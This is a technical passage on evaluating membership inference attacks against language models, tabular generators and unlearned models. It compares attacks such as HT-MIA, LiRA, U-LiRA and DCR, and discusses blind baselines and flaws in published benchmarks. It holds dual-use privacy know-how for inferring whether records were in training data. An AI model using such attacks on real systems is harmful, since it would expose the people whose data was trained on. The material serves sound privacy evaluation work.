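Jawad and colleagues split each of four datasets in half and fine-tuned models on one half for a single pass. They compared HT-MIA with seven established attacks and two newer ones, EZ-MIA and WBC. EZ-MIA ignores the tokens that the model predicts correctly, and WBC combines comparisons over windows of text. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for seven of the ten attacks against Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model.

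| Attack | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Clinical notes | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 26.7% | 3.9% | 26.4% | 2.2% |
| Zlib | 29.3% | 2.5% | 24.1% | 2.3% |
| Min-K++ | 12.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Ratio | 77.2% | 1.8% | 28.4% | 2.5% |
| HT-MIA | 61.0% | 50.0% | 38.4% | 4.8% |
| EZ-MIA | 79.5% | 61.5% | 43.0% | 7.1% |
| WBC | 80.3% | 40.4% | 37.7% | 7.8% |

An evaluator who ran only Ratio on the Wikipedia model would have found 1.8% of members at a low FPR, while HT-MIA found half. The evaluator could not have predicted this poor result from Ratio's AUC, which was 0.837, higher than the loss attack's 0.755. On film reviews, however, Ratio beat HT-MIA.

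The ranking of attacks can also change with model size. On the synthetic clinical notes, HT-MIA had a TPR of 12.4% and Ratio 4.9% against a model with 8 billion parameters. Against a model with 70 billion, HT-MIA had 6.6% and Ratio 12.2%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since retraining with another seed changed HT-MIA's AUC by nearly 0.06 in one test.

Some low scores were clearly failures of the attack. SPV-MIA compares how the target and a reference model respond to paraphrases of a text. On clinical notes, it had an AUC of 0.836 against Qwen but only 0.527 against LLaMA-3.2-1B, even though the plain loss attack reached 0.821 on the same model.

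HT-MIA's results also depend on the reference model. When Jawad and colleagues replaced the original Qwen reference with an older model from the same family, the attack's TPR at 1% FPR on clinical notes fell from 38.4% to 27.7%. With a reference model that tokenizes text differently, the TPR fell to zero and the AUC to 0.525. An evaluator who sees HT-MIA fail should therefore check that the target and reference models tokenize text the same way.

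This suite of ten attacks lacks two kinds. The first compares many models fine-tuned with and without each record, as LiRA does, and an evaluator who can repeat the fine-tuning should add one. The second is a label-only attack, which the suite needs if users receive only the generated text, because HT-MIA and most of the others require the probability of every token. PETAL is a label-only attack that relies on how close the model's tokens are in meaning to the real ones.

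### When the data gives the answer away

An attack on a language model can score well without detecting any trace of training when members and non-members come from different dates or sources. Researchers testing a model someone else pretrained often cannot get a random sample of held-out data, so some have used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members.

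Suppose the members are news articles from 2023 or earlier and the non-members are articles from 2024. If 60% of the later articles mention the year 2024 and only 2% of the earlier ones do, a rule that guesses "non-member" whenever it finds "2024" is right 79% of the time when the two groups are the same size, without ever querying the model. A loss attack also benefits from the difference in dates, because the model is bad at predicting names and events newer than its training data. The model would give older articles a lower loss even if it had trained on none of them.

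Hayes and colleagues note that several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on datasets of this kind, but that the same sort of attack often barely beats guessing when members and non-members come from the same distribution. They cite *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) on this problem.

A blind baseline is a classifier that uses the records but has no access to the model. The evaluator trains a text classifier on half of the members and non-members, using clues such as words, dates, length and formatting, and tests it on the other half. If membership was assigned at random, the baseline's AUC should be close to 0.5. If the baseline reaches 0.8, an attack with an AUC of 0.8 on the same records is no evidence that the model leaks. Subtracting one AUC from the other doesn't measure the leakage, because the attack and the baseline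 may use different clues in the data.

For a fine-tuned model, the evaluator can also run the attack on the original pretrained model. That model has not trained on either half of the fine-tuning data, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 means the two halves differ in some way other than membership. HT-MIA and Ratio need a second reference model for this check, because comparing the original model with itself would give every text the same score.

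Neither check can correct for a dataset whose members and non-members are badly matched. The evaluator needs records that the developer held out at random, or canaries inserted at random before training. The same problem can arise with any kind of data, for example if the members are X-rays from one hospital and the non-members are from another.

### Attacks on pretraining data

Hayes and colleagues avoided mismatched data by training their own models on random halves of a web text collection. They used 128 reference models for each attack and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The table shows LiRA's AUC in some of their experiments.

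| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass | 0.689 |
| 489 million | One pass | 0.547 |
| 1,018 million | One pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass over the full dataset | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half of it | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

Repeating the data made the attack much more successful on average, but at the lowest FPRs the TPR sometimes fell after more passes. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable when the dataset grew with the model. When Hayes and colleagues fixed the dataset at about 8.3 million texts, the TPR rose steadily with model size.

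They also had to adapt LiRA. On a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.576 when it used the model's logits (its raw outputs before they become probabilities), averaged over the text, and 0.678 when it used the loss. An evaluator who used logits, as is usual for image classifiers, might have concluded that the attack hardly worked on text.

The number of reference models determined which attack was better. With four, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. RMIA also needs a large comparison set at low FPRs. If it compares each text with 10,000 others, its score has only about 10,000 possible values, which is too coarse for an FPR well below 0.01%.

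Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not members. Hayes and colleagues then tested whether they could extract the 713 members by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and measuring how likely it was to produce the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest one. A successful membership attack does not mean that the model will reproduce the text, so a suite for language models should test extraction separately.

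These results show that pretraining leaves detectable traces, but they don't settle how much today's far larger models leak. The largest model tested had only about a billion parameters, and most of the models were trained on each text once. Newer attacks might also find more. Jawad and colleagues describe two from 2026: InfoRMIA looks for the particular tokens a model has memorised, and LUMIA uses the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities.

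### Synthetic tables

A hospital might train a generator on patient records and publish only the synthetic records, leaving an attacker no model to query. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* tested eight attacks that need only the synthetic table and a reference set of real records from the same population. If the generator has memorised a patient's record, synthetic records tend to cluster more closely around it than the reference records do.

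The researchers ran the attacks on nine kinds of generator and 57 datasets, with five training seeds for each pair, which gave 2,565 cases. No attack was best in every case. DPI, the most successful, had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of cases and the highest TPR at a fixed low FPR in 19.1%. The paper gives that FPR as 1% in one place and 10% in another.

They also combined the eight attacks by averaging their scores, taking a weighted average and using a majority vote. The next table ranks all 11 strategies by AUC, with 1 as the best. To measure each attack's contribution, they removed it from the ensemble and recorded how much the result changed. The last column ranks the eight attacks by that change.

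| Strategy | Signal | Mean rank out of 11 | Mean contribution rank out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All eight | 3.7 | – |
| Majority vote | All eight | 3.7 | – |
| Plain average | All eight | 4.3 | – |
| DPI | Ratio of synthetic to reference records among the nearest neighbours | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| DCR | Distance to the nearest synthetic record | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| DOMIAS | Density of synthetic records divided by density of reference records | 6.0 | 5.2 |
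| Classifier | Output of a classifier that separates synthetic from reference records | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Gen-LRA | How much adding the record to the reference set helps explain the synthetic data | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Monte Carlo | Share of synthetic records within a set distance | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| LOGAN | Like Classifier, but with a network trained against a generator | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| DCR-Diff | DCR, adjusted for the nearest reference record | 7.8 | 3.8 |

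DCR-Diff was the worst attack on its own but the second most useful in an ensemble. The researchers conclude that a modest attack is worth including if its scores are sufficiently uncorrelated with those of the other attacks. On data from one generator, TabSyn, many pairs of attacks were only weakly correlated and disagreed on 20% to 40% of records.

A small calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose one attack's average score is 0.5 standard deviations higher for members than for non-members, and a weaker attack's is 0.3 higher. If the scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ within each group, their average separates members from non-members by

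(0.5 + 0.3) / √(2 + 2ρ)

standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores, the stronger attack alone has an AUC of 0.638. Adding the weaker one raises this to 0.655 if ρ is 0, but lowers it to 0.614 if ρ is 0.9. The plain average beats the stronger attack only if ρ is below 0.28.

The benchmark supports this argument less directly than the paper suggests. The paper counts DCR among the attacks that did not excel alone, but DCR was the second-best single attack by AUC and also contributed most. Removing one attack at a time also undervalues attacks that resemble each other. DPI, DOMIAS and Classifier all compare synthetic with reference data, so when one is removed, the others can supply much of the same evidence. DCR-Diff's low rank may be partly due to an error. The published formula subtracts both distances, whereas a correction for the reference data should reward records that are far from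 it. If the code follows the formula, the attack was weaker than it should have been.

The ensembles were more dependable than single attacks but not always the best choice. A randomly chosen ensemble had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets. Yet DCR had the highest AUC of all 11 strategies in 12.0% of cases, compared with 9.4% for the best ensemble. The weighted average had an advantage because its weights came from the attacks' success in the same benchmark. In a new evaluation, the weights should come from other datasets.

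Ranks do not measure how much any generator leaked, since an attack can rank first with an AUC of 0.51, so a test of a defence still needs each attack's TPR at a low FPR. The developer can also run a stronger attack than an outsider can, by training shadow generators with and without each record and calibrating the distance or density scores separately for each record. The researchers left out such attacks because a data publisher can withhold details of the generator, but an evaluator working for the publisher has those details.

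### Testing whether a model has forgotten

People sometimes ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Retraining without those records would remove their influence, but it can be expensive. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model. The records to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data the retain set.

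Even after perfect unlearning, a membership inference attack may flag pictures in the forget set as members, because a model can predict a typical picture well without training on it. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 model without a randomly chosen 5% of the training data and ran LiRA on the missing pictures. LiRA correctly classified only 30.5% of them as non-members, so judged by LiRA alone, even full retraining would seem to have left about 70% of the pictures in the model.

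Some unlearning methods deliberately raise the model's loss on the forget set. If they raise it too far, the model predicts those records much worse than a model that had never seen them would. An ordinary attack would then call the records non-members, but this result would be misleading because an attacker who knew about the unlearning could recognise them by their unusually high loss.

The evaluator should ask whether an attack can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set. If the two have the same distribution of outputs, no attack on those outputs can do better than guessing. The only major change LiRA needs for this test is that its "with" curve comes from models that trained on the record and then unlearned it, so every shadow model used for that curve has to go through the complete unlearning procedure. The "without" curve still comes from models that never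 trained on the record.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version, called U-LiRA. The team, some of whom later tested pretrained language models, trained 256 CIFAR-10 models and applied each unlearning method to 40 random forget sets per model, each containing 200 pictures from one class. They compared U-LiRA with the strongest attack used in earlier unlearning papers. That attack applies one rule to all records.

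Before unlearning, the older attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the older attack was right less than 55% of the time, which suggested that little trace of the removed data remained. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the older attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score 58% to 62%. The older attack did worse even though it had trained on labelled outputs from the target model and U-LiRA had not.

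Hayes and colleagues also found a large difference between the two attacks with PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 invented ones, which included private facts, false statements and random strings. They then tried to make the model unlearn one of these three groups at a time. U-LiRA stayed at least 80% accurate on the private facts and false statements. On random strings, one unlearning method worked best after two passes, but by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as before unlearning.

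The comparison in the language-model test was not quite fair, however. The models that stood in for retrained ones were trained on none of the 300 invented examples, while the unlearned models were trained on all 300 and then had unlearning applied to only 100. Some of the difference that U-LiRA detected may therefore have come from the other 200. A cleaner test would also train the stand-in models on those 200.

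Chen and colleagues compared two newer unlearning methods, SalUn and SFRon, on CIFAR-100. They set up each attack on a retrained model, using the retain set as members and test images as non-members. They then applied the attack to the unlearned models and measured how far its accuracy differed from that on the retrained model. A smaller difference counted as better unlearning.

With the most accurate attacks, SFRon generally came closer to retraining than SalUn when the forget set was a whole class or a random 5% or 10% of the data, while SalUn generally came closer when it was a random 50%. But the size of the difference, and sometimes which method came closer, changed with the attack, so a developer could make either method look better by choosing the attack.

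In the earlier study, the two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. Those methods ranged from nearly useless to fairly effective, and a weak attack may be enough to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues compared only two methods, so a small change in one attack's result could more easily reverse the order.

Matching attack accuracy is also a weak test of forgetting. An attack could flag 20 of 100 forgotten records in both the unlearned and the retrained model, but flag different records in each. U-LiRA avoids this problem by comparing the two kinds of model record by record. An evaluator who lacks the compute for U-LiRA should at least retrain several times with different seeds and compare the retrained models to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

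Before testing an unlearning method, the evaluator should check that each attack can detect the change that unlearning is supposed to produce. Chen and colleagues did this by testing whether an attack classified the forget set as members of the original model and non-members of the retrained one. One version of BlindMI, which classifies records in groups, was right 91.0% of the time on average, compared with 73.6% for LiRA. LiRA did best when the forget set was a whole class, at 94.4%. As in their other tests, they ran LiRA with only a few shadow models.

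The suite should also cover the retain set, because unlearning can expose people who never asked for deletion. Many methods continue training on the retain set to preserve accuracy, which can make the model memorise those records more strongly. In Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, U-LiRA's confidence about membership rose for over half of the retained images after unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, and for nearly 70% after unlearning with NegGrad+.
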